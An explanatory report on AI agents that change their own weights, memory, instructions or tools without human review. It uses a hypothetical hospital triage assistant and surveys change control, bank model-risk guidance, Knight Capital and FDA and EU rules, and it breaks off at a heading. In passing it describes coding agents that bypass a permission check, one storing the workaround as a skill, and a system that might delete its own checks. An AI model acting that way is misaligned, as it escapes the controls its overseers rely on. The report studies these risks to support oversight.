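# AI Systems That Modify Themselves Without Human Review: Risks to Oversight, Professional Judgement and Accountability

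## How deployed AI systems change themselves

A self-modifying AI system is a deployed system whose own operation changes how it will behave later. Most software, such as a payroll program, behaves the same way until someone installs a new version, and organisations have arranged their safety checks around installation. Systems built on large language models increasingly change between installations. Some keep notes on past cases and consult them later. Others revise the instructions they run under or write small programs for their own future use. Often no person examines these changes before they take effect.

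Many of these systems are agents, AI systems that use tools such as files, code and websites to pursue a task over many steps. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defined a self-evolving agent as one that modifies its parameters, context, tools or structure based on its own experience, with lasting effect, to perform better in future. It described evolution without human involvement as an aspiration rather than the norm. But partial versions already run in commercial products, and even these raise the question of who should approve the changes.

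In a hypothetical emergency department, an assistant built on a language model reads the nurse's notes on each arriving patient and suggests how urgently a doctor should see them. The nurse makes the decision and afterwards rates the suggestion from one to five. At 2 a.m. each night, a program gathers the day's cases and ratings, has the model draft better instructions for the assistant, and saves the draft as the live version. When the day shift arrives at seven, the assistant is working under new instructions that nobody on the staff has read.

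### What can change

Such a system contains a model whose weights, the numbers set by training, determine its outputs. Changing the weights after deployment used to be slow, but Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, now changes those of its coding model, Composer, several times a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes the cycle. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with the current version and converts users' reactions into reward signals. It then computes an adjustment to all the weights, runs the adjusted model through test suites, and deploys it if the tests show no significant regression. The whole process takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the rate at which Composer's edits stayed in customers' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Other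 systems create their own training problems. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines one called Absolute-Zero, in which a single model alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them, and trains on the outcome.

Everything around the model can also change while its weights stay the same. An agent's memory is a store of notes or records of past cases that it consults when handling new ones. The agent modifies itself when it writes to this store, but not when it only looks things up in a fixed one. AgentNet, another system that Shao and colleagues examined, saves both successful and failed attempts and gives the model the relevant ones when a new task arrives. To illustrate what can follow, they describe a customer service agent whose records link refunds with good feedback and which starts offering refunds that nobody requested.

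A prompt is the set of instructions a model receives before each conversation. A system that can edit its own prompt can change its behaviour at once. The system in *EvoTest* (2025) rewrites its prompt, memory, settings and tool-use routines between attempts at a task. The triage assistant is simpler and rewrites only its prompt.

Agents also acquire tools. An agent may write a short program for a task, save it and reuse it weeks later, or it may fetch code from a public repository such as GitHub. Systems can also change their workflow, which sets the order of steps and divides the work between several models. AFlow, also among the systems in Shao and colleagues' study, searches through candidate workflows written as code and uses the results of trial runs to improve them. Agents can also rewrite the application code around their tools and workflow. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable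 Machine* gives the example of a logistics company whose routing agent rewrites its own scheduling code overnight.

| What changes | Typical trigger | When it takes effect | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A training run on data from use | Hours at the fastest, then for every user of the new version | Staff with access to the training system, though the numbers are close to unreadable |
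| Memory | A finished case or a user's correction | The next time the agent retrieves the note | Anyone with access to the store |
| Instructions | Poor ratings, a failed attempt or a nightly schedule | The next conversation | Anyone who can open the file |
| Tools | A task the agent has no tool for | The next call to the tool | A programmer who reads the code |
| Workflow and application code | Scored trial runs or a schedule | The next run or restart | A programmer, most easily with a version history |

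The last column describes who could look, whether or not anyone does. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) ranks an agent's written self-description as the easiest layer to inspect, memory as harder and weights as hardest. Tallam also distinguishes between changing the instructions, which alters what the model receives, and changing the weights, which alters the model that interprets them, so the same prompt may produce different behaviour. The table does not show this distinction. The layers also affect each other, because new instructions change what an agent stores in memory, and memory may later supply the training data.

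### The update rule

Shao and colleagues, building on Gao and colleagues, write one step of self-modification as

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

Here θ is the set of system components that can change, and θ′ is the same set after the update. Shao and colleagues list the model, memory, tools and workflow; Gao and colleagues group the prompt and memory under "context". The record τ contains what the system observed and did at each step of the task. The feedback r may be a score or a written comment, either from outside or from the system's own evaluation of its work. The function f is the procedure that turns θ, τ and r into θ′.

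The rule repeats over a series of tasks: θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ). Each version is an input to the next, so a mistake that enters on Monday night is part of the starting point on Tuesday. Designers choose f to maximize total utility across all the tasks, and utility usually means task performance. The objective has no separate term for safety or permission, so designers who want either have to build it into the feedback or add it as a constraint.

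*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides f into several operations in which the system proposes candidate updates, selects one or none of them, and commits the selection. Execution and feedback come before these operations and complete the cycle, which in the hospital might run as follows.

On Monday the assistant handles the day's patients, a log records the cases, and nurses rate the assistant's work. Suppose the low ratings cluster on patients with mild chest discomfort, whom the assistant marked as urgent and the nurses did not. At two in the morning, the program drafts revisions to the assistant's instructions. One tells the assistant not to mark patients under forty as urgent if they have chest discomfort and normal vital signs. Another tells it to ask the nurse more questions first. The program estimates which draft would have earned the best ratings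 on Monday's cases, picks the rule about patients under forty, and saves it. On Tuesday the assistant follows that rule with every patient.

Every step here worked as designed, but r was a weak point because it relied on ratings that nurses gave within minutes, on a busy shift. If one of those patients turned out to have a heart condition, that was discovered days later in another department, which has no rating form. The program therefore optimised for agreement with the triage desk, which is related to good triage but not the same.

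The example also shows that human feedback is different from human review. People supply r every day, but nobody reviews θ′. The hospital could truthfully tell a regulator that its clinicians' judgement shapes the assistant daily, even though no clinician had approved a single change.

Chen and colleagues base the selection step on an estimate of how useful each candidate is and on an authorisation condition, which is the evidence of safety and permission that a candidate needs before the system commits it. They insist on keeping the two separate, arguing that success in one episode is evidence of usefulness but does not give permission for wider reuse. The triage assistant, as described, requires no evidence of safety or permission before it commits a candidate.

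So far f itself has stayed fixed. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses this to distinguish persistent adaptation, in which a system carries changes into later work, from recursive development, in which it changes the procedure that generates, evaluates or admits future changes. Recursive development is the idea behind AI that builds its successors, which several laboratories are pursuing. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of that work, concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. It also concludes that existing studies do not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

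The deployed triage assistant's nightly program stays the same however often the instructions change. The assistant would become recursive if it could also rewrite that program, for instance by deleting a check that slowed it down. The distinction therefore depends on what a system can change, and the kind of company that owns it is a poor guide. Stanford Law School argues that the logistics firm's routing agent may count as recursive, whether or not the firm considers itself an AI company.

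### Four cases that are easy to confuse

An agent that reads an error message and tries another approach is correcting itself within a task, and the correction is lost when the task ends. *Learning to Self-Evolve* (2026) calls this "intra-episode" and *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls it "intra-test-time". Both replace "intra-" with "inter-" for changes that carry over to later tasks. Gong and colleagues describe two coding agents that find the same workaround for bypassing a permission check. One uses it and retains nothing. The other stores it as a reusable skill, earns a high score, and applies it again in later jobs. Both agents bypass the check, but only the second has modified itself. Although the first agent itself retains nothing, if it left a file or a ticket behind, another agent may later read it and treat its contents as settled.

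In persistent self-modification, a system makes a lasting change to itself based on experience from use, without waiting for anyone to review it. The second agent did this, and the triage assistant does it every night. Shao and colleagues tested agents that change in this way and found losses of safety whether the agents changed their model, memory, tools or workflow.

In scheduled retraining, the maker gathers data, trains a new version, tests it and releases it when its own staff are ready. The deployed system does not bring about the change. Composer is a borderline case. It resembles retraining because Cursor's engineers built the training loop, monitor it and have corrected its reward signals. But users' reactions to the model's own work determine the direction of each update, so Composer counts as self-modifying under the definition at the start. How it is classified probably matters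 less than whether anyone examines each version. Jackson and colleagues describe test suites and monitoring but mention no person who signs off each five-hourly release.

A supplier can also replace or alter the underlying model without saying so. This is not self-modification, though the hospital may find it hard to tell the difference. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users get, without corresponding public disclosure. A new safety filter, a revised hidden prompt or a different rule for routing requests can count, even if the model's weights stay the same. The paper scores nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or versioned model names, but only two published a central list showing which version a general-purpose name currently points to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat"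 for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten releases, although it recorded those releases in public notes that customers could have followed.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured how such changes affect evidence. The study had language models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university, and repeated this over thirteen months. Of four models audited in September 2025, two had been retired a year later and a third was no longer available by the same route. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its pattern of bias was significantly different, and its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Facchini calls it product drift when the provider replaces or removes the model behind a name, and version drift when the provider keeps the model but changes how it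 is delivered. Providers' notice periods ranged from zero to six months.

This extends beyond a few well-known names. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers queried 189 hosted models from ten providers every hour for more than four months, looking for shifts in the probabilities attached to the output. They identified 37 suspected changes at seven providers, though the method cannot explain the shifts it detects. When the researchers asked about earlier cases, two of the providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

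All four cases can occur in one system in one week. The triage assistant may rephrase a question mid-conversation, rewrite its prompt that night, receive a new model version that the maker announced in advance, and later start running on a model that the supplier altered without notice. The altered model would then be following instructions that the nightly program had fitted to the earlier one. The hospital's log would show no change, because the instruction file would be the same as before.

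### The steps of change control, and which ones disappear

Change control is the procedure an organisation uses to propose, test, authorise, record and, if need be, reverse a change to a system. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a standard version. The organisation first documents a baseline, which is an agreed description of the system, and decides which types of change need control. Someone then proposes a change, and staff with the necessary skills analyse its likely effects and test it. A responsible person or board considers the analysis and approves or rejects the change. The organisation records the decision, implements any approved change, monitors the results, and keeps earlier versions so that it can restore one if needed, which is called a rollback.

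Correction within a task removes none of these steps, because it leaves the system unchanged. In that case, the organisation needs a log of the agent's actions. The table covers the other cases from the point of view of the organisation that uses the system, such as the hospital.

| Step | Persistent self-modification | Scheduled retraining by the maker | Silent replacement by the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
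| Baseline | Out of date after the first update | The maker renews it with each release | Still on file, but describes a different model |
| Proposal | The system drafts it and no person receives it | The maker's staff draft it | The user organisation receives none |
| Impact analysis | Missing | Done by the maker, who may not know the local setting | Missing for the user organisation |
| Testing | Only if the designers built it in | Done by the maker, and by the user organisation if it has notice | Only after the fact |
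| Approval | Missing | The maker approves; the user organisation may control when it adopts the version | Missing for the user organisation |
| Record | Only if the designers built a log | Release notes | Partial or absent |
| Monitoring | Possible, against a moving baseline | Possible | Possible, and often the only step left |
| Earlier versions | Only if the system saves copies | Available until the maker retires them | At the supplier's discretion |

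Impact analysis, testing and approval can be lost for different reasons. A supplier that alters a model may have carefully analysed, tested and approved the change, but its customers take no part in that process. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary software components, which developers version, test and explicitly adopt. With persistent self-modification, the analysis, testing and approval may not happen at all. The designers deliberately removed approval to gain speed, and the impact analysis disappeared too because its main use was to inform the approver.

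Read literally, two controls in the NIST catalogue would cause problems for the triage assistant. One uses automated mechanisms to block every change until the designated approvals arrive. The other has the system respond automatically to unauthorised changes to the baseline, for instance with an alert or a halt. Under these controls, the nightly rewrite would set off an alarm every morning. But a hospital could easily avoid this, because NIST lets each organisation determine which types of change it will control. A hospital that listed software versions but not prompt text could follow its procedure faithfully while the assistant's behaviour gradually moved away from what the hospital had tested and approved.

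Most of the disagreement about governing these systems concerns the authorisation condition, meaning what must happen after a change is selected and before it is committed. Under per-change approval, a person must authorise each material change before it takes effect. A change is material if it is large enough to affect safety, performance or the system's approved purpose. Under advance approval, a regulator or owner can authorise a bounded range of future changes once, together with the method for testing them. Under automated acceptance, a change may take effect as soon as it passes preset tests, without human review.

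## The case for a person approving every material change

Per-change approval lets a self-modifying system propose a change to itself but not adopt it. The old version keeps running until a person who had no part in drafting the proposal has read and approved it.

One benefit of requiring approval is that every change can be traced to a named person. If the triage assistant ranks a patient wrongly because of a new instruction, the hospital can ask who authorised the instruction and on what evidence. At present nobody could answer, because nobody judged whether the instruction was sound. A person who expects to explain a decision also has a reason to read the draft carefully.

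Approval also separates the proposer from the authoriser. In the triage assistant, the nurses' ratings both shape the draft and decide whether it takes effect, so there is no separate check to catch a flaw in the ratings. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a system that replayed past cases to test the rules an agent proposed for itself. Of 383 proposals that the system rejected on the replay evidence, 211 (55%) had fixed the failure that prompted them but made protected behaviour worse. A check of only the original failure would have admitted all 211. The system that rejected them was software, so the result supports having a separate judge but does not show that the judge must be human.

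The argument is strongest where errors are permanent. Rolling back a change does not bring back a patient whom the hospital has already sent home. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that, for agents in general, restoring the old configuration leaves irreversible outside effects in place. For agents that can modify records or trigger other processes, the paper suggests holding a change for approval or running it in "shadow mode", where the new version produces outputs that nobody acts on.

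Finally, regular approval keeps people in practice. A doctor who has read sixty nightly revisions will probably spot a strange one sooner than a doctor who first opens the file after an accident. This assumes that reviewers read carefully and catch the problems they should, which experiments would have to test.

### Where the rule comes from

In software release, separation of duties means that someone other than the programmer who wrote a change must put it into the live system. Stanford Law School extends this principle to AI. It says that some design choices make systems ungovernable, including letting a model release its own code changes without dual control, which requires a second party to agree.

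Banks applied the principle to mathematical models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued joint guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7. According to OCC (2011), the staff who validate a model should generally have no role in building or using it and no stake in whether it passes, and they should have explicit authority to challenge the developers. If they find significant deficiencies, the bank should stop using the model or tightly restrict its use until it has resolved them. Material changes should be validated as well as new models. Only approved parties should be able to change the code, and the bank should log every change. The triage assistant would not meet this standard.

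On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, SR 26-2, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the 2011 version. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by experts independent enough to be objective and with enough standing to get things changed. But it drops the minimum of one review a year and the sentence about validating material changes. The frequency and scope of changes are now one factor among several in deciding how often to validate. Banks face no supervisory criticism merely for departing from the guidance. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI, so the guidance does not cover an agent that rewrites its own instructions.

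On November 4, 2026, the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners of AI systems at banks, named after the US government's new term for AI. It suggests that uses with graver consequences may warrant more direct human oversight and more independent validation. Technical sophistication matters less, since a simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, points out that the framework sets no new expectations for banks. US bank regulators thus still favour independent human judgement, but these documents do not oblige a bank to have a person approve each change an agent makes to itself.

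The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) long relied on a stricter version of this rule for medical software. Its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, reports that the agency had typically cleared only "locked" algorithms, which give the same result whenever they receive the same input and do not change with use. A maker could still build a better version, but a change beyond the original authorisation would probably need another FDA review. Outsiders therefore examined significant new versions before they reached patients. The FDA wrote the paper to propose another route for software that learns in use, which it said the traditional approach was not designed for.

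### Knight Capital

The best-documented example of a missing review comes from finance. In 2012 Knight Capital Americas handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its automated router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what went wrong.

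Knight was preparing new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on August 1. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The new code also reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Starting on July 27, Knight installed the code in stages on its eight servers, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

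When orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server, they activated Power Peg. The old function had originally stopped once an order was filled, because a counter tracked the shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, so the server now kept sending new orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million. It later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, in what SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule on brokers' market access.

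Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Later, while trying to stop the losses, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made matters worse, because the flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have revealed the missed server and prevented the events. This is good evidence for a second look before release, and against relying on rollback alone. It is weaker evidence for human judgement, because people had written and installed Knight's change, and the missing check was a clerical comparison of eight servers that software could also do. The SEC also faulted the firm for lacking automatic limits. Nothing compared the orders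 leaving SMARS with those entering it, and the main risk monitor depended on people watching a screen that did not display the limits, although senior staff did see the positions growing when the market opened.

### Who asks for approval now, and of what

Stanford Law School proposes that company boards ask management whether a system can alter its own code or training procedures without human review of each material change. Its recommended controls include tamper-proof logs and an approval gate that blocks unauthorised self-modification. The proposal depends heavily on the word "material" but does not define it.

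The FDA's paper has a usable definition of a material change, taken from the agency's guidance on software changes. A change may need new review if it introduces or modifies a risk that could cause significant harm, alters a control against such harm, or significantly affects what the device does clinically or how well it does it. For learning software, the paper adds changes to the intended use and major changes to the algorithm. Except for the test on algorithm changes, these tests concern effects on patients more than which part of the software has changed.

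Engineers more often set limits by component, usually at the model's weights. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, treats self-modification of weights as out of scope for production systems. He also wants human review before an agent's new skills go into general use, especially in healthcare, finance and law. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) applies a similar limit to agents that process credit applications. The agents may rewrite their instructions and the logic of their tools, but the model stays fixed, and a digital fingerprint identifies its exact version. This lets a supervisor read each change as a named edit to a text, which is not possible with an update to the weights. However, the paper leaves human approval of these edits optional for whoever deploys the system, and did not simulate it.

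*Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026) describes a security tool that runs the early stages of improvement automatically in an isolated research environment, but releases no new model to users until a person approves it. The tool first tries the simplest and most reversible remedy, such as a new prompt, and changes the model's weights only when measurements show that the simpler remedy is not enough. This reduces the number of changes that are hard to review.

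Commercial products differ in whether a user must approve changes before they take effect. According to the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), Google's Gemini CLI applies the memories and skills it automatically extracts only after the user approves them. Anthropic's Claude Code writes project memory immediately and lets the user inspect and edit it, so a user may have worked with a note in effect before reviewing it.

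### The volume objection

The main objection is that there are too many changes for people to read. Suppose a system makes *n* changes a day, a careful review takes *m* minutes, and a reviewer can spend *h* hours of a shift on reviews. The number of reviewers needed on duty is

reviewers = (n × m) / (60 × h)

The figures in the table are illustrative and set *h* at six hours.

| System | Changes per day | Minutes per review | Hours of review per day | Reviewers on duty |
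|---|---|---|---|---|
| One assistant that rewrites its instructions nightly | 1 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Forty such assistants | 40 | 30 | 20 | 3.3 |
| One assistant that saves a note on each of 200 patients | 200 | 5 | 16.7 | 2.8 |
| Forty note-saving assistants | 8,000 | 5 | 667 | 111 |

The hospital in the last row would need about 156 reviewers to cover seven days a week if each works five, before allowing for holidays. Five minutes is also optimistic, since a note's effect may depend on which other notes the assistant retrieves with it.

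Hiring more reviewers would not always remove the delay that approval adds. Cursor trains each version of its Composer model on how people used the previous one, in a cycle of about five hours. If approval took another eight hours, the cycle would take thirteen, and Cursor could release fewer than two versions a day instead of four or five. Extra reviewers could divide up the work on one version, but they could not start on the next, because it would not exist until users had worked with the approved one.

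Delaying a change also has safety risks, because the old version stays live with whatever fault the change would have fixed. A reviewer who rejects a good change also does harm, which rarely appears in incident reports.

Defenders of human approval can answer that the volume of changes is partly a choice. A hospital does not have to let forty assistants write 8,000 permanent notes a day. It could discard most of the notes, or combine them into a weekly proposal that one person can read. Stanford Law School accepts that monitoring is expensive and that qualified experts are scarce, but it treats a company that omits the controls for those reasons as having made a deliberate decision, which may count against its directors later. This seems right about responsibility, but it does not make the reviews any cheaper, and an organisation that batches its changes gives up some of the speed for which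 it bought the system.

### Sorting changes by risk

A more common reply is to have people review only the risky changes. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes a platform that improves deployed agents from records of their work and sorts changes by how easily it can undo them. Edits to prompts, tool definitions and skills may take effect automatically once they pass evaluation, because the platform can reverse them by overwriting the file. A person must sign off on weight updates. The platform could reverse these too, but a trained model evaluates them, and the paper shows that such evaluators can fail silently. If an evaluation fails or cannot run, the change does not take effect, and the platform records what was missing so that a person can see which changes are waiting.

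*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* sorts changes by how widely they apply. An agent may store a fact about one code project for narrow use and check it again on retrieval, whereas a revised tool may need wider tests and a prepared rollback. *Instruction-Level Weight Shaping* (2025) describes a lighter arrangement, in which accepted changes take effect and administrators have a set period to reverse them with one click. This suits changes whose early effects do little damage, but it does not require a person to approve each change.

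Tiering greatly reduces the amount of review needed. If 2% of the 8,000 daily notes count as material and each of those gets a thirty-minute review, the hospital needs 80 hours of review a day, or about 13 people on duty. The other 7,840 notes take effect unread. If the sorting rule misclassifies one in a thousand of them, about eight material changes a day take effect without review. The rule therefore deserves at least as much review as any single change, particularly if the system applies it to its own proposals.

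Even perfect sorting of individual changes would miss their combined effect. *Self-Healing Harness* found that performance declined as rules accumulated, although each rule had passed its own validation. Knight Capital had a similar problem after it moved the counter in 2005. The move broke a function that nobody was using, so a risk-based scheme might well have placed it in the lowest tier. It did no harm for seven years, until another change reactivated the old function.

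Reviewers can recover some of this by examining the whole system at intervals, as SR 11-7 required at least once a year, or by sampling the low tier. Reading 100 of the 7,840 notes would take a little over eight hours a day. But these checks find a bad change after it has taken effect, whereas per-change approval is meant to stop it beforehand.

### The triage assistant under this rule

In the hospital, the nightly program would run as before until its last step, when it would save the chosen draft as a proposal. The assistant would start Tuesday with Monday's instructions. In the morning, an emergency physician would read the draft rule about chest discomfort in patients under forty.

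The hospital's definition of a material change determines whether the physician sees the draft at all. The draft clearly qualifies under the FDA's criteria, because it affects which patients wait and modifies a risk of serious harm. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* classifies it as an edit to a prompt, which may take effect without a person's approval once it passes evaluation. The hospital could restore the file in seconds, as that scheme assumes, but a young patient with a heart condition may have gone home before anyone does so. For a system like this one, the effect on patients is the better test, and most changes to the assistant's clinical instructions would meet it.

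The physician knows that heart disease is uncommon under forty but does happen, which the ratings don't reflect. The physician could ask how many similar patients the hospital later admitted, and could reject the rule and approve the draft with the extra questions instead. In the spirit of SR 11-7, the hospital should not give this job to a manager judged on waiting times, because a rule that marks fewer patients as urgent may improve the manager's figures.

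The approval should also name the version of the model that will follow the instructions, because the physician cannot review a replacement that the supplier makes silently. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* reports that even on locally run software, an automatic file migration changed the weights during an experiment without any action by the operator. If the hospital learns of such a change, it has to treat the earlier approval as lapsed.

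Reviewing one draft a night takes about half an hour a day, so the volume objection has little force for this assistant. A bigger worry is that after two months of harmless drafts, the physician could easily approve the next one unread, and the log would then show a review that never took place.

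## The case for approving a range of changes in advance

With advance approval, people decide what the system may become before it changes. They approve a written plan once instead of reviewing each new version.

Medical device regulation has a well-developed system for approving a range of changes in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* traces the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the maker submits with the device, to a 2019 FDA discussion paper. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm alert, dates the first plans to as early as 2020. Congress gave the plans a statutory basis in December 2022. The FDA then published detailed advice in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued the current version,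 under the same title, in August 2025.

Approving a range of changes in advance can save reviewers a lot of time. If a plan takes *R* hours to review and a single change takes *m* hours, reviewing the plan saves time once there are more than *R*/*m* changes. Suppose the plan takes 100 hours. The triage assistant, with one half-hour review a night, would reach that point after 200 nights. An assistant that stores 200 notes a day, each taking five minutes to review, would reach it after six days.

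A plan also sets the pass mark before anyone has seen a result. A maker that has spent months on a new version has an incentive to judge its scores good enough, and a reviewer who sees the version and the scores together may accept that judgement. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that takes such products through FDA review, compares a PCCP to "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". In test-driven development, programmers write the tests before the code. The reviewer of a plan also sees all the intended changes together, while someone who reads one draft a night never does.

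These advantages depend on how well people can describe a change that does not exist yet.

### What a plan contains

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) covers changes that would otherwise need a new submission to the FDA. It has three parts, and Ballard Spahr (2025), another law firm, lists the same three in its summary of the August 2025 guidance.

The description of modifications lists what the maker intends to change. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes, each of which the maker can test. A maker might retrain the model to improve a measured aspect of performance, accept the same kind of input from new equipment, or tune the device for a subgroup of the patients it already serves. The device must keep its intended use.

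The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. Developers should have no access to the test data. The maker should compare each new version with both the original device and the version before it. If a version misses its pass mark and the maker cannot trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, the maker should record the failure and leave the change out.

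The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change on its own, then covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect.

In terms of the update rule, the plan fixes *f*, the procedure that produces changes, and lets θ, the parts of the system that can change, vary within limits. A maker will generally need a new submission to alter the plan, so neither the maker nor the system can widen its own permission.

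The description must also state whether software will install the changes automatically or a person will help review or release them. The FDA says it "will consider" plans with automatic changes, but it does not encourage them. It notes that they add complexity and suggests that makers set limits on the range of automatic updates. Separately, the FDA's quality rules require makers to review and approve changes to a device's design. A PCCP therefore removes the FDA's review of each change but not the maker's, and it is not obvious how a maker would review and approve a change that software installs automatically.

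Changes can be global, with the same update for every device, or local, with different updates for different hospitals or patients. The maker has to say which local conditions justify a local change. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for patients with a particular disorder and installs the new version only at the sites where it applies.

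The maker should state on the label that the device uses machine learning, that it has an authorised plan, and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. As changes take effect, the maker should add what changed, how it tested the change and how well the device now performs. The label should describe a change only once it has reached the user's version. Under these rules, the day shift could at least look up what the assistant's new instructions do.

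Rollback gets less attention. An appendix lists many questions for makers to consider, including whether there will be criteria or a plan for returning devices to a previous version. That may be enough for a device that changes once a year while an engineer supervises, but the plan for a device that changes automatically every night should name the measurement that triggers a rollback and the person who can order one.

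If a maker departs from the plan, the device will generally count as "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can seek to seize it or obtain an injunction. Choosing not to make a planned change does not count as departing from the plan.

### A patient monitor inside and outside its plan

The FDA works through a hypothetical monitor for intensive care. Its software reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when it detects that a patient is becoming unstable. Staff hear too many false alarms, so the plan allows the maker to retrain the model on more data. The retrained version must produce significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity, the share of genuine emergencies it detects, may not fall more than a set margin below that of the original device:

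s(new) ≥ s(original) − z

The FDA leaves the numbers blank. If the original sensitivity were 92% and the margin two percentage points, the new version's sensitivity would have to be at least 90%, and the maker would have to show this with a statistical test, not just an estimate.

Suppose the maker collects the data, retrains the model, and meets both conditions. It confirms that the plan describes this change, and then that it followed the protocol. It updates the label, informs users, documents the change in its own records, and releases the new version without a new submission to the FDA.

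In the second scenario, the maker retrains the model and finds that the false alarm rate and sensitivity have not changed. But the new model can also predict instability before it begins, and the maker wants to advertise this. The first check fails because the plan does not cover prediction or include a method for testing it. The maker therefore needs a new submission, even though the device performs no worse on anything that was measured.

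An early warning changes what clinicians do. They might treat a patient who is still stable, so a false prediction does a different kind of harm from a false alarm. Nobody had examined that harm when the FDA authorised the plan. The FDA's other examples rest on the same reasoning.

| Device and change | In the plan? | Protocol followed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor, fewer false alarms | Yes | Yes | Release and document |
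| Monitor, new predictive claim | No | No method exists | New submission |
| Skin lesion software, two more smartphones that meet the camera specification | Yes | Yes | Release and document |
| Skin lesion software, version for patients to use themselves | No | No method exists | New submission |
| Ventilator software, planned retraining judged against a different reference standard | Yes | No | New submission |

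The ventilator case is the strictest. The maker changed the device as it had said it would and departed from its plan only in how it decided the right answer. This strictness is sensible, because a maker that can change the standard for right answers after the fact can pass any test.

### The European counterpart

The EU's AI Act similarly allows some changes planned in advance without a new assessment. A provider (roughly, the maker) must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, and must repeat it after any "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 43(4) says that changes to the system and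 its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

A recital to the Act describes continued learning as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions. This description seems broad enough to cover an assistant that rewrites its own instructions while its weights stay fixed, although a court could read it more narrowly.

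Article 15 applies whether or not the provider planned the changes. If a system keeps learning, its provider must design it to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs shape later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops. The triage assistant has a feedback loop of this kind. Once the assistant stops marking younger patients with chest discomfort as urgent, nurses may come to see that as normal, and their ratings will then support the rule.

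The two regimes differ in who approves the range. In the United States, the FDA reviews the plan. The EU Act lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses, and for most uses on that list the provider does the assessment itself. Triage software would need an outside assessment if it were also a medical device that requires third-party certification. Otherwise the provider authorises its own future changes. It must still write the limits down beforehand, which has some value, but nobody independent reviews them.

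These duties do not yet bind providers of high-risk systems. The Act originally applied them from August 2026 for listed uses such as triage, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Amendments that the EU institutions agreed in 2026 moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Providers of systems already on the market by then must comply only if the system's design later changes significantly. A system that rewrites itself might make such a change without any action by its provider.

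### Few makers have a plan

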